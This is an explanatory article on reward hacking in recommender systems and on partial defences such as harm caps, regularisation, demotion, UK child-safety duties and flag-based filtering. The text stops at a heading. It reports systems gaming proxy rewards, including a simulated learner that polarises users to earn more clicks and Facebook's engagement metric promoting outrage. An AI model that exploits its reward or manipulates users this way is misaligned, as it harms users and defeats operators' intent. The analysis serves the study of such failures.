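# Partial defences against reward hacking in deployed recommender systems: harm floors, regularisation toward a prior policy, independent audits and adversarial testing

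## How a recommender comes to exploit its own reward

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from far more than anyone could look through, such as posts in a social feed, videos on a video app or products in an online shop. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), one such system, Facebook's News Feed, accounted for most of the time that nearly three billion users spent on the platform.

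The people who run a recommender want it to pick items that are valuable to users. They cannot observe this true value, so they train the system to increase a proxy reward that they can measure, such as clicks, comments or minutes watched. Engineers choose the proxy because it usually tracks true value well enough, but a system that optimises it strongly can end up increasing it at users' expense. Researchers call this reward hacking.

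Four defences limit the damage from reward hacking without changing the proxy reward. A harm floor sets a minimum standard of safety that the system must meet, however much proxy reward a breach would bring. Regularisation penalises a new version of the system for moving far from an earlier, trusted one. In an independent audit, people who do not answer to the team that built the system check what it does. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, searches before launch for the inputs and conditions that make the system fail. All four act at particular points in the process that turns a pool of posts into a feed.

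### From a pool of posts to one screen

X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In May, X (2026) added a version that outsiders can run end to end. The design is common enough to serve as a guide.

Recommendation starts with candidate retrieval, which narrows everything on the platform to a set small enough to examine post by post. X retrieves posts from the accounts a user follows and from a global pool, which a machine-learning model searches for posts that match the user. The system then attaches details to each candidate, such as engagement statistics and facts about the author, and filters out posts that should not be ranked. A harm filter, which is a classifier that removes items it predicts to be harmful, belongs at this stage.

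The system then ranks the remaining posts. For each post, a neural network predicts how likely the user is to engage with it in each of several ways, and the system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. According to codepointer's code walkthrough, *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the sum includes 18 predicted probabilities and one further metric. Four of the weights are negative, so the predictions attached to them lower a post's score.

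Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, all of them at the social media company ShareChat, call this kind of procedure "exceedingly common" in deployed systems, and note that public accounts describe Facebook's and TikTok's rankers in the same way. For a user u and an item i, the score is

score(u, i) = a₁·f₁(u, i) + a₂·f₂(u, i) + … + a_d·f_d(u, i)

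where each f is a predicted behaviour or some other objective, and each a is its weight. The system sorts by this score and shows the top of the list.

A recommender's rankings depend heavily on the weights it gives to different user actions. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* examines the partial code that Twitter released in 2023, in which one reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. If 10% of viewers would retweet one post and 1% would reply to another, the posts score 0.10 and 0.27 on those two actions alone, so the second ranks higher even though a tenth as many viewers would respond to it. If people reply mostly to argue, this weighting promotes posts that start arguments.

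Finally, the system logs what it showed and what the user did, and engineers retrain the models on the logs. A recommender's policy is the rule by which it picks items, usually a set of probabilities. The policy that produced the logs is the logging policy. It also serves as the base policy when engineers limit how far the new policy can differ from it. The logs contain responses only to items the logging policy showed. Engineers therefore know very little about items it rarely showed, but the new policy may show those items constantly.

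### When a rising proxy counts as hacking

Many systems optimise an imperfect measure without making anyone worse off, so the term "reward hacking" needs a threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides one in two steps.

They first define a reasonable proxy as one whose correlation r with true value is above zero under the base policy. For each recommendation made under that policy, the calculation takes how far the proxy reward and the true value each fall above or below their averages, in standard deviations, and multiplies the two. The average of these products is r. Requiring r to be above zero excludes measures such as the exact opposite of true value. A system that maximised that measure would do terrible things, but nobody would say that it had hacked a good measure.

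Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true value on average than the base policy: J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where J(π, R) is the average true value that policy π earns. If optimisation leaves a feed mediocre but no worse than before, that is not reward hacking.

The base policy therefore provides both the evidence that the proxy is good and the baseline for judging whether a system is hacking its reward. If the base policy produces a bad feed, a system that improves on it is not reward hacking, however poor the result. The evidence also covers only the items that the base policy tends to show, since an item that makes up one recommendation in a thousand has little effect on a correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues address this second weakness by penalising departures from what the base policy usually does.

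An invented feed makes the definition concrete. It has four kinds of item and ignores differences between users.

| Kind of item | Share under base policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Good | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Outrage | 0.09 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 3 | −5 |

When each kind is weighted by its share, the base policy earns a proxy reward of 0.08 + 0.75 + 0.18 + 0.03 = 1.04 and a true value of 0 + 0.75 − 0.045 − 0.05 = 0.655. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.29, which is modest but positive, so the proxy passes.

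Almost all of that correlation comes from the contrast between dull items and good ones. Without the dull items, the correlation among the other three kinds is very nearly −1, so the more engaging an item is, the worse it is for the user. The overall figure of 0.29 doesn't show that the proxy is decent at identifying dull items but badly misleading about the rest.

If the system optimises only by removing dull items and keeping the rest in proportion, the proxy reward rises to 1.6 and true value to about 1.09. The best feed for users contains only good items and earns 1.5 on both measures. The system can raise the proxy reward above 1.5 only by including outrage or harmful items. With 13% harmful items and 87% good ones, the proxy reward is 1.695 and true value is back at its starting level of 0.655. Replacing any more good items with harmful ones is reward hacking. If the system purely maximises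 the proxy reward, it ends up showing only harmful items, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of −5.

An engineer with only the proxy to look at would have read 1.04, 1.6, 1.695 and 3, and seen steady progress.

### Errors in the prediction

The figures in the table are exact. Real systems work with estimates, and an optimiser that picks the highest estimate tends to pick items whose estimates are too high.

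Evaluating policies from logs makes this worse. To judge a new policy without launching it, engineers commonly reweight the old records. If the new policy would make a choice ten times as often as the logging policy did, each record of that choice counts ten times. In the invented feed, a policy of showing only harmful items would give each logged harmful item a weight of 100 and every other record a weight of zero. The estimate from a log of 1,000 recommendations would then depend on only about ten of them, and the policy would score highly if the users who saw those ten happened to linger.

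Jeunen and colleagues use the method to choose the weights, tuning them towards a "North Star" such as long-term retention or growth. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They warn that maximising the estimate directly would probably lead to overfitting, where the policy fits chance patterns in the log, so they maximise a cautious lower bound instead.

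More data or more caution reduces this kind of error. Neither would help in the invented feed, where the predictions are perfect and maximisation still ends at −5.

### Behaviour that is not value: Facebook in 2018

People comment on posts that infuriate them and watch things they later regret. An operator can be wrong to reward such behaviour even when its model predicts it correctly. The best-documented case on a large platform is Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed.

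Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* that the update aimed to connect people more and have them consume less media in isolation. In his January announcement, he explained that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to interact with friends about and rank those higher. Facebook also had a business motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

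Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz reported from internal documents that a like earned one point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It used the points as its internal measure of success and organised the feed to produce as many as possible.

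By that measure and related ones, the change worked. Time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. That summer, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. Internal researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

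This appears to meet the definition of reward hacking if the ranking used before 2018 is the base policy. The proxy rose, or at least fell more slowly, while the closest available measure of true value fell. However, the survey figures are not public, and according to one memo, the change showed people more posts from close connections, which users found more meaningful. Facebook's spokesman rejected the idea that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, which is reasonable but addresses a broader charge than the one about feed quality.

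Facebook's ranking formula once counted an "angry" reaction as five likes, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post report on internal documents. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing the reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When Facebook finally set the weight to zero, users got less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the platform did not change, so the weight had not even been increasing engagement.

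Other fixes did involve a trade-off with MSI, and a company can choose to keep its proxy even when it knows that the proxy diverges from its users' interests. One component, "downstream MSI", ranked posts higher if the system predicted that people would share or comment on them further along a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced it for civic and health content in the spring of 2020, after early tests had cut the spread of false posts. Mark Zuckerberg declined to go further if doing so would materially reduce MSI.

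In this case, unlike in the invented feed, publishers and politicians noticed what the ranker rewarded. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. Neither is a neutral witness, since the party was estimating its own conduct and Peretti's traffic depended on the formula. If they were right, the pool of candidate posts got worse before the ranker had chosen anything, and a correlation measured on the old pool no longer described the new one.

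### Influence on the users themselves

A recommender that optimises over a long period can also raise its reward by changing what people will click on later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studies this in reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward.

The causal model has four parts: the recommendation, the record of the user's recent clicks, the reward the system computes from that record, and the user's actual interests, which the system never observes. A user's clicks may not reflect those interests. Two students may click on the same three articles about campus politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs, and the recommender cannot distinguish between them.

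Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal diagram to trace the paths from recommendation to reward. On the intended path, a recommendation changes the click record, which produces the reward. But a recommendation can also change the user's interests, which change later clicks, which produce reward. They call user tampering "learnable" when this second path exists and yields reward. To determine whether a given system has learned it, they compare its policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever choose differently in the same situation, the system exploits tampering.

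One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans see promise in it, but point out that someone who developed an interest in politics on her own would keep getting a feed based on her old interests. Distinguishing natural changes in a user's preferences from those the recommender induces is an open problem.

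Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small simulation in which a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five users has a starting probability of clicking on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's articles rises on average, up to a ceiling of 0.75. The recommender learns through Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They chose its simple form over the neural-network version that industry prefers because the simple form provably converges on the best policy.

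With partisan users, the learned policy ran in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested for the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked. For the remaining half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which he was now more likely to click. At the starting click rates, showing the strong-left user seven right-wing articles loses about two clicks. If this raises his click rate to the maximum, showing him fifteen left-wing articles afterwards gains about five extra clicks. The policy used the same three phases on four partisan users who had not appeared in training. With the centrist, whom the simulation made immune to polarisation, it followed his existing preferences.

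Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude baseline that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then kept recommending the source with the best click rate so far. It earned similar total reward without any strategy for polarising users. The learner therefore had little to gain from tampering, yet it settled on tampering in each of several rounds of retraining. The comparison is imperfect because about three of the baseline's ten random picks will come from the opposing side, which slightly raises its reward.

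The paper acknowledges that all this happens in a toy world. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the polarising effect, based on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarise people. The result is good evidence that a capable learner will find such an effect if one exists, but the simulation cannot show how strong the effect is in real people or whether an industrial system would find it among millions of items. The simulation also includes clicks but no true value, so calling the outcome reward hacking requires the further judgement that polarised users are worse off. Most readers will probably accept that judgement.

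### Why the defences are partial

Operators should fix the flaws they can in a proxy, as the angry emoji shows, but they cannot make it impossible to exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues cite an earlier result by Skalse and colleagues, which shows that a proxy can withstand any amount of optimisation only if it is in effect the true reward on a different scale. Nobody can write down the true reward for a news feed.

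The four defences are partial because none of them corrects the proxy reward. With a harm floor in the invented feed, a harmful item still scores 3, an outrage item 2 and a good item 1.5, so the recommender favours outrage for the slots that the floor closes to harmful items. A penalty for moving away from the base policy slows the shift towards high-scoring items but doesn't change which items score highly. An auditor may discover that harmful items are worth −5 to users, but an independent audit by definition does not feed its findings into the training reward. Red-teamers find failures that somebody then has to patch, but the incentive that produced those failures remains.

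Facebook's engineers ran into a crude version of the problem when they tried to demote bad posts by halving their scores. According to Nieman Lab, this pushed most such posts well down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top.

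## Limits on harm written into the objective

A harm floor sets a required outcome, usually as a cap on how much harm the operator will tolerate. When Facebook's engineers halved the scores of bad posts, they set the size of the penalty but not the resulting level of harm.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Write J(π, R̃) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, H(π) for the average harm it does, and c for the cap on harm. The problem is then

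maximise J(π, R̃) over all policies π, subject to H(π) ≤ c

In the simplest version, H is the share of recommendations that a classifier or a human reviewer judges harmful.

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so engineers fold the limit into the reward. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π, R̃) − λ·(H(π) − c), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is a price on harm, and the algorithm finds the right price by trial. It first improves the policy against L while holding λ still. It then measures how much harm the new policy does and resets the price:

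λ ← max(0, λ + η·(H(π) − c))

where η is a small step size. While harm exceeds the cap, H(π) − c is positive, so λ rises and harmful items lose ground in every round. Once harm falls below the cap, the difference turns negative and λ comes down again. The "max" stops λ from going below zero, where the system would earn a bonus for doing harm. If the best policy for the proxy does little harm anyway, λ stays at zero and the floor costs nothing.

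In the invented feed, a harmful item earns 3 in proxy reward and an outrage item earns 2. Suppose the operator caps harmful items at 1%, their share under the base policy, and sets η to 0.1. At first λ is zero and the policy shows only harmful items. This is 99 percentage points over the cap, so λ rises by 0.099 a round. After eleven rounds λ is 1.089, which reduces the reward for a harmful item to 1.911, and the policy switches entirely to outrage. Harm is now one percentage point under the cap, so λ falls by 0.001 a round. After about 90 rounds it drops below 1, and the policy shows only harmful items for one round before λ rises back above 1.

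From then on, the policy shows every user a feed made up entirely of harmful posts in one round out of every hundred, so the long-run average is exactly 1%. Real policies change more gradually and swing less, and engineers can average the policies from many rounds. Still, an operator who checks only the long-run average could miss a week when the share of harmful posts is unusually high.

In the steady solution, the feed is 1% harmful items and 99% outrage, and λ equals 1, the difference between the proxy rewards for the two kinds of item. The feed's proxy reward is 2.01, but its true value is 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.01 × (−5) = −0.545.

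Without the cap, true value fell from 0.655 to −5. The cap prevents nearly four-fifths of that fall, but the feed is still worse than the base policy's, so reward hacking occurs even though the floor is never breached. Tightening the cap to zero barely helps, because a feed of pure outrage is worth −0.5.

If the operator also caps outrage at its original 9%, good items fill the remaining 90% and true value rises to 1.255, well above where it started. Constrained optimisation therefore works well, but only against harms the operator has identified and can measure.

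### Penalties, bans and demotions

An operator could subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every harmful item instead of updating a multiplier, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In the invented feed, a penalty of 0.9 changes nothing and a penalty of 1.1 removes all harmful items. If harmful posts later become more engaging and score 3.5, the penalty of 1.1 stops working, while an adjustable multiplier would rise to 1.5 and restore the cap.

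| Rule | Resulting feed | Proxy reward before penalties | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | All harmful | 3 | −5 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.9 | All harmful | 3 | −5 |
| Fixed penalty of 1.1 | All outrage | 2 | −0.5 |
| Halve harmful scores | All outrage | 2 | −0.5 |
| Ban harmful items | All outrage | 2 | −0.5 |
| Cap harmful at 1% | 1% harmful, 99% outrage | 2.01 | −0.545 |
| Cap harmful at 1% and outrage at 9% | 1% harmful, 9% outrage, 90% good | 1.56 | 1.255 |

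A ban and a cap on the average look almost the same in the table because the invented feed treats all users alike, but real users differ. If 1,000 people each see 100 posts, a 1% cap allows 1,000 harmful views, and ten people could receive all of them without breaking the rule. The optimiser will tend to show harmful posts to the users who engage with them most, who may well be the people least able to look away. Separate caps for each user or each vulnerable group would limit this, but each estimate of harm would rest on much less data.

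A ban on each harmful item, enforced by a harm filter, leaves no allowance of harm for the recommender to concentrate. But the ban fails on any harmful item the filter misses, and ranking tends to push those items towards the top.

Demotion lowers an item's score but keeps it in the pool. It suits content that an operator is unwilling to remove, but it has the same weakness as other fixed penalties. Even a post with a modest score can still be shown after demotion if the system has little else to show.

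### Kuaishou's constraints

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has put a constrained objective into production. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue et al., 2023) describes the method, which makes total watch time the main goal and requires every other response, such as likes, shares or comments, to reach at least a minimum level.

They found the usual multiplier method a poor fit, partly because the other responses are so rare. In KuaiRand, a public dataset from a video app, users clicked on 37.7% of the videos in the log, liked 1.61%, commented on 0.24% and gave "hate" feedback on 0.048%. A model trained on a weighted sum of these learns mostly about the common ones. Each constraint also needs its own multiplier, and testing combinations is slow when each trial requires a long training run.

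Their method has two stages. Stage one trains a separate policy for each of the other responses and ignores watch time. Each policy comes with a critic, a model that predicts how much of that response will follow from the user's current state. The policy then shifts towards videos that do better than the critic predicted. Stage two trains the main policy on watch time while keeping it close to the stage-one policies, as measured by KL divergence, the average log ratio of two policies' probabilities. With a single stage-one policy π₂, the ideal main policy is

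π*(a | s) ∝ π₂(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / λ)

Here a is a video, s is the user's state, and A is how much more watch time the video brings than the critic predicted. The formula takes the probability that π₂ would assign to the video and scales it up or down according to A. The main policy stays near π₂ when λ is large and is driven mainly by watch time when λ is small.

This formula no longer includes the minimum levels. The engineers choose one λ by hand for all the responses, and the update doesn't check whether a response such as comments has stayed above its minimum. The likely reason is that constraint levels were hard to specify in practice, as Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) remark in a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*. So although the problem is defined with minimum levels, the deployed solution is closer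 to a fixed penalty for distance.

The method performed well by its own measures. On KuaiRand, with results estimated by reweighting the logs, it raised watch time by 2.23% and likes by 18.8%, and reduced "hate" responses by 18.8%, compared with a policy that imitated the logged one. A standard constrained method that combined all the responses into one reward raised watch time by 1.7% but increased "hate" by 28.1%. With a separate critic for each response, that method instead reduced "hate" by 8.5%. A method that sought a balance among all the responses reduced "hate" by 57% but also reduced watch time by 7.4%. "Hate" is the closest measure of harm in the study, and these results suggest that a rare harm signal can have too little influence when engineers add it to a more common signal.

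The live test compared each method with the platform's existing ranker over one day:

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Stage one only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Both stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Cai and colleagues label the weighted sum a constrained method, but in the 2022 version they report the same four figures for an ordinary learner with a fixed weight. The live comparison therefore never tested a self-adjusting multiplier. Comments also fell under the full method. They attribute this to a natural trade-off with watch time, but it may be noise, because they treat changes in interactions as statistically significant only at 1% or more.

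What the constraints protect matters more for harm floors. The live version left out "hate" and kept shares, downloads and comments, which an infuriating video can also attract. According to the 2022 version, companies compete for watch time, so the other responses "could be sacrificed mildly". The same mathematics would work with a safety measure in place of shares, but neither paper reports a live test of this.

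### Demotion at YouTube and Facebook

Platforms have more experience with demoting content, particularly borderline content. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a report for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, defines borderline content as harmful content that falls just short of breaking the law or a platform's rules.

YouTube began recommending borderline content less often in the United States in January 2019. That December, in a blog post called *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, it claimed an average 70% drop in the time people spent watching such content through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. If that is right, demotion can greatly reduce this kind of viewing. But YouTube was assessing its own work, and the figure leaves out viewing through subscriptions and searches. It also does not show what people watched instead,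 which in the invented feed made the difference between a true value of −0.545 and one of 1.255.

A failure at Facebook offers a different kind of evidence, because it shows roughly what a defence had been achieving before it stopped working. *A Facebook Bug Led to Increased Views of Harmful Content Over Six Months* (Heath, 2022, in The Verge) reports that engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed in October 2021. The system had stopped properly demoting posts from repeat offenders whom fact-checkers had flagged, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. Engineers could not find the cause at first, and the surge subsided and returned several times before they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

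Taken at face value, a 30% rise means the demotions had been preventing at most 30 of every 130 views, or about 23%. The estimate is rough because the 30% was a peak and some demotions may have kept working throughout. Meta, Facebook's owner, said the fault caused only small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. Even going by the peak figure, the demotions seem to have been a useful but fairly weak defence, and the company took months to fix the fault after learning that something was wrong.

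### A legal floor for children's feeds

UK law now requires a harm floor for children's feeds. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services that children are likely to use must run "proportionate systems and processes" designed to keep the most harmful content from children of any age. This category includes pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. For other harmful content, such as bullying, services must protect the age groups at risk. These duties took effect on July 25, 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026).

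In its draft codes of practice, Ofcom proposed that higher-risk services filter the most harmful content out of children's feeds and demote other harmful content. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on protecting children under Online Safety Act 2023* describes the final rule as a requirement to filter harmful content from children's feeds wherever a recommender poses a medium or high risk. In the final version, Ofcom also asks services to be more cautious about doubtful items. Figueiredo (2025), in *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*, quoted a senior Ofcom official's call for a "precautionary" approach that goes beyond content already flagged as harmful.

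These duties concern the design of systems and, unlike the constrained problem, set no numerical limit c. Companies may also use alternative measures if those are effective. A company can therefore argue that it complies even if many children still see harmful posts.

Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) cites a survey from November and December 2025 in which 73% of 11-to-17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, about the same share as before the duties began. When asked about one particular instance, 35% said they had come across it while scrolling their feed, the most common route. The 73% figure doesn't reflect how much harmful content each child saw, so a child who saw twenty harmful posts in the earlier period and two in the later one counts the same in both. It also includes harmful content from other sources,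 such as games. The survey could therefore miss a real reduction in what feeds show, though it gives no sign of a large one.

In October 2026 Ofcom published its first statutory review, *Report on content harmful to children*. According to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms*, the review found "no significant change" in the proportion of children encountering harmful content during the first nine months, and no evidence that the harm had become less severe. It did find reductions on some services, including YouTube, Pinterest and Facebook. The review period ended before spring 2026, when Ofcom increased its pressure on the largest platforms.

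Some of the details resemble the drift in the invented feed. UA.News' *Ofcom finds no reduction in share of children seeing harmful content*, relaying the Guardian's account, reports that boys who watch motivational and self-improvement videos can quickly move on to misogynistic and racist posts. The people posting them use distorted hashtags and coded wording to get past moderation. Ofcom has also recommended that the government add content promoting body stigma and depression to the harms listed in the Act, according to Takvim's *Çocuklarımız tehdit altında, yasa çıktı ama engelleyemedi!*. A longer list would help in the way the second cap did, but a regulator can add a category only after somebody has noticed the harm.

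A harm floor for children also protects only users the service recognises as children. When Ofcom opened its investigation into TikTok in July 2026, it cited evidence that age-inference models such as TikTok's may have missed a significant proportion of children.

Enforcement against the big feeds is at an early stage. Ofcom began with suicide forums, harassment forums and pornography sites. In March 2026 it wrote to the companies behind the services most popular with children and demanded safer feeds, among other things. Meta agreed to extend Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook. Ofcom reported in May that TikTok and YouTube had made no significant new commitments and maintained that their feeds were already safe. According to CNA's *TikTok, YouTube lag on UK child safety as rivals act, regulator says*, TikTok replied that the regulator had overlooked its safety features,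 and YouTube called its protections "industry-leading".

A breach could cost TikTok up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Takvim reported that the investigation was still open, with no finding of a breach. Ofcom has fined 11 providers more than £7 million in total under the Act since October 2025, according to LBC's *Ofcom opens investigation into Meta over potential failure to comply*. Fines of that size are unlikely to deter a large platform, so deterrence depends on whether Ofcom will use its maximum powers and win the court cases that follow. Meta, TikTok and X are already challenging those powers.

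### Legitimate posts that the floor catches

Critics object that floors suppress a lot of legitimate speech, especially when regulators ask for precaution. The objection has some merit when harmful posts are rare, because a filter with a low error rate can still block more legitimate posts than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 posts in 10,000 are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful posts and 198 legitimate ones. More than two-thirds of the blocked posts are legitimate, yet 98% of legitimate posts get through, and people who argue about over-blocking often quote only one of these figures.

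Kaplan (2025), then Meta's new head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two in every ten of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been errors. He put removals at less than 1% of each day's content, which would mean that Meta wrongly removed fewer than two posts in every thousand. He was arguing for looser rules, so he had little reason to understate the errors. He also wrote that Meta was demoting too much content based only on predictions that it might break a rule, and that the company would end most of those demotions.

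In its integrity report for the following quarter, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views to about 0.09%. Other things also changed in those months, so the looser rules may not explain all of the rise. On these figures, over-blocking was a real problem that Meta could reduce substantially, though doing so probably exposed users to more harm.

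Those numbers are for removal, which is harsher than a floor on recommendations because a post that a harm filter keeps out of the feed can remain on its author's page, where followers and searchers can still find it. How much viewers lose when a post is blocked depends on what replaces it. In the invented feed, a post that is harmful with probability p and good otherwise has an expected value of 1.5 − 6.5p. If a dull post would replace it, blocking raises the expected value once p exceeds about 0.23. If an outrage post would replace it, the threshold rises to about 0.31.

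This calculation leaves out the author, who loses an audience and may never learn why. It also requires the operator to know how much a harmful post harms a viewer. An operator can avoid estimating that harm by deciding what rate of unwanted items it will accept and using viewers' complaints to find the threshold that meets it.

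## Caps on unwanted items set from users' negative feedback

De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, describe a way to cap unwanted recommendations using the "Not interested" or "Do not recommend" buttons that many platforms already have. The operator chooses the highest share of flagged recommendations it will accept, and past flags determine how strict the filter must be to stay within that limit. This method adjusts a single number, the filter's strictness, after the recommender has been trained, whereas a Lagrangian multiplier changes what the recommender learns.

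### Setting the threshold

The system gives each item a risk score r between 0 and 1 for each user, such as the predicted probability that the user will flag it. It keeps only items for which 1 − r is at least a threshold λ, so raising λ makes the filter stricter. A ranker then sorts the remaining items, for example by predicted watch time, and shows the top few.

To choose λ, the operator sets aside some users' records as a calibration set, which plays no part in training. For each candidate threshold, it works out what each of these n users would have seen and what share of that list they flagged. Call the average of these shares R̂(λ) and the target α. The rule for choosing λ is known as conformal risk control and comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It picks the smallest λ that satisfies

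n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

Suppose the operator has 19 calibration users, shows each a list of five videos, and wants users to flag no more than 10% of recommendations on average. The adjusted average on the left of the formula is then the sum of the 19 users' flagged shares plus 1, all divided by 20.

| Threshold λ | Flagged videos left in 95 slots | Plain average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
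| 0 | 10 | 10.5% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 7 | 7.4% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.1% | 7% |

The rule gives a threshold of 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 would meet the 10% target on the plain average, but the average must stay within 10% even after adding a twentieth user who flags everything on their list, which is what the extra 1 represents. With thousands of calibration users, the adjustment is tiny.

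If the next user comes from the same population as the 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the one left out, so the newcomer's expected flagged share is the average over all 20. The operator chooses λ without the newcomer's data, but the extra 1 ensures that this λ is at least as strict as the one all 20 records would have required. The guarantee therefore holds as long as a stricter threshold never increases anyone's flagged share, a condition called monotonicity.

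### When a stricter filter makes a list worse

Removing items can increase the flagged share, although De Toni and colleagues argue that it cannot. If a user would flag one video in a list of five, the share is 20%. Removing one of the other four without replacing it raises the share to 25%.

Their method of refilling lists comes close to solving this. They introduced it because filtering shortens lists, and a strict target can require an empty one. The system fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched without flagging. If every removed video is replaced by one the user will not flag, the list stays at five videos and the number of flagged videos cannot rise, so monotonicity holds.

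However, their published algorithm adds the previously watched videos to the pool and sorts the whole pool again, instead of refilling slot by slot. Suppose a list has two slots and the candidates, in order of predicted watch time, are a good new video, a safe repeat and a video the user would flag. At first the list contains the first two, neither of which the user would flag. If the good new video's risk score is wrong and a higher threshold removes it, the unwanted video moves up into the second slot and the flagged share rises from zero to 50%.

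De Toni and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that monotonicity might fail if the measure accounted for an item's position. They point to a fix from Angelopoulos and colleagues that works whatever causes the failure. For each calibration user, the operator replaces the flagged share at each threshold with the highest share found at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the filter much stricter than necessary.

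Without the repair, the theory offers little reassurance. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes that the rule "can fail arbitrarily badly" when monotonicity does not hold, and offers guarantees that depend instead on how much the result changes when the operator adds or removes one record. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that an operator choosing among m thresholds with n calibration users can overshoot the target by an amount that grows roughly with √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds and 10,000 users, their bound on the overshoot is 1.8 percentage points. That is tolerable for a target of 20%, but most users flag well under 1% of what they watch, so the overshoot could exceed the share they would flag with no filter at all.

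### What people flag on Kuaishou

The figures on flagging come from KuaiRand, the Kuaishou dataset that Cai and colleagues also used. It covers 27,000 users from April 8 to May 8, 2022. About 29% of them flagged at least one video with the "Do not recommend" or "Report" button. De Toni and colleagues analysed only this group. Further filtering left 7,601 users, who had watched a median of 4,623 videos each.

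Even in this group, 60% of users flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, and 96% flagged fewer than one in 100. Flagging takes several taps, so many people probably skip what they dislike instead. A flag is therefore good evidence that someone did not want a video, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they did.

Watch time is a poor substitute for negative feedback. De Toni and colleagues compared how much of each video people watched and found similar distributions for flagged and unflagged videos. In both groups, many views ended almost at once and another cluster ended near the full length. Training a recommender to maximise watch time therefore does little to stop it recommending the videos that people flag.

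Kuaishou also seems to have acted on flags inconsistently, since about 8% of the users saw a video again after flagging it. Mozilla has tested how well the equivalent buttons work on YouTube.

Previously watched videos were fairly safe replacements. Of the videos that users saw more than once, only 0.11% were flagged on the second viewing but not the first, and users had mostly skipped these immediately the first time. When De Toni and colleagues refilled lists with any unflagged repeat, the flagged share exceeded the target, but it stayed within the target when they used only repeats that the user had watched for at least some time.

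### Fewer flags, weaker rankings

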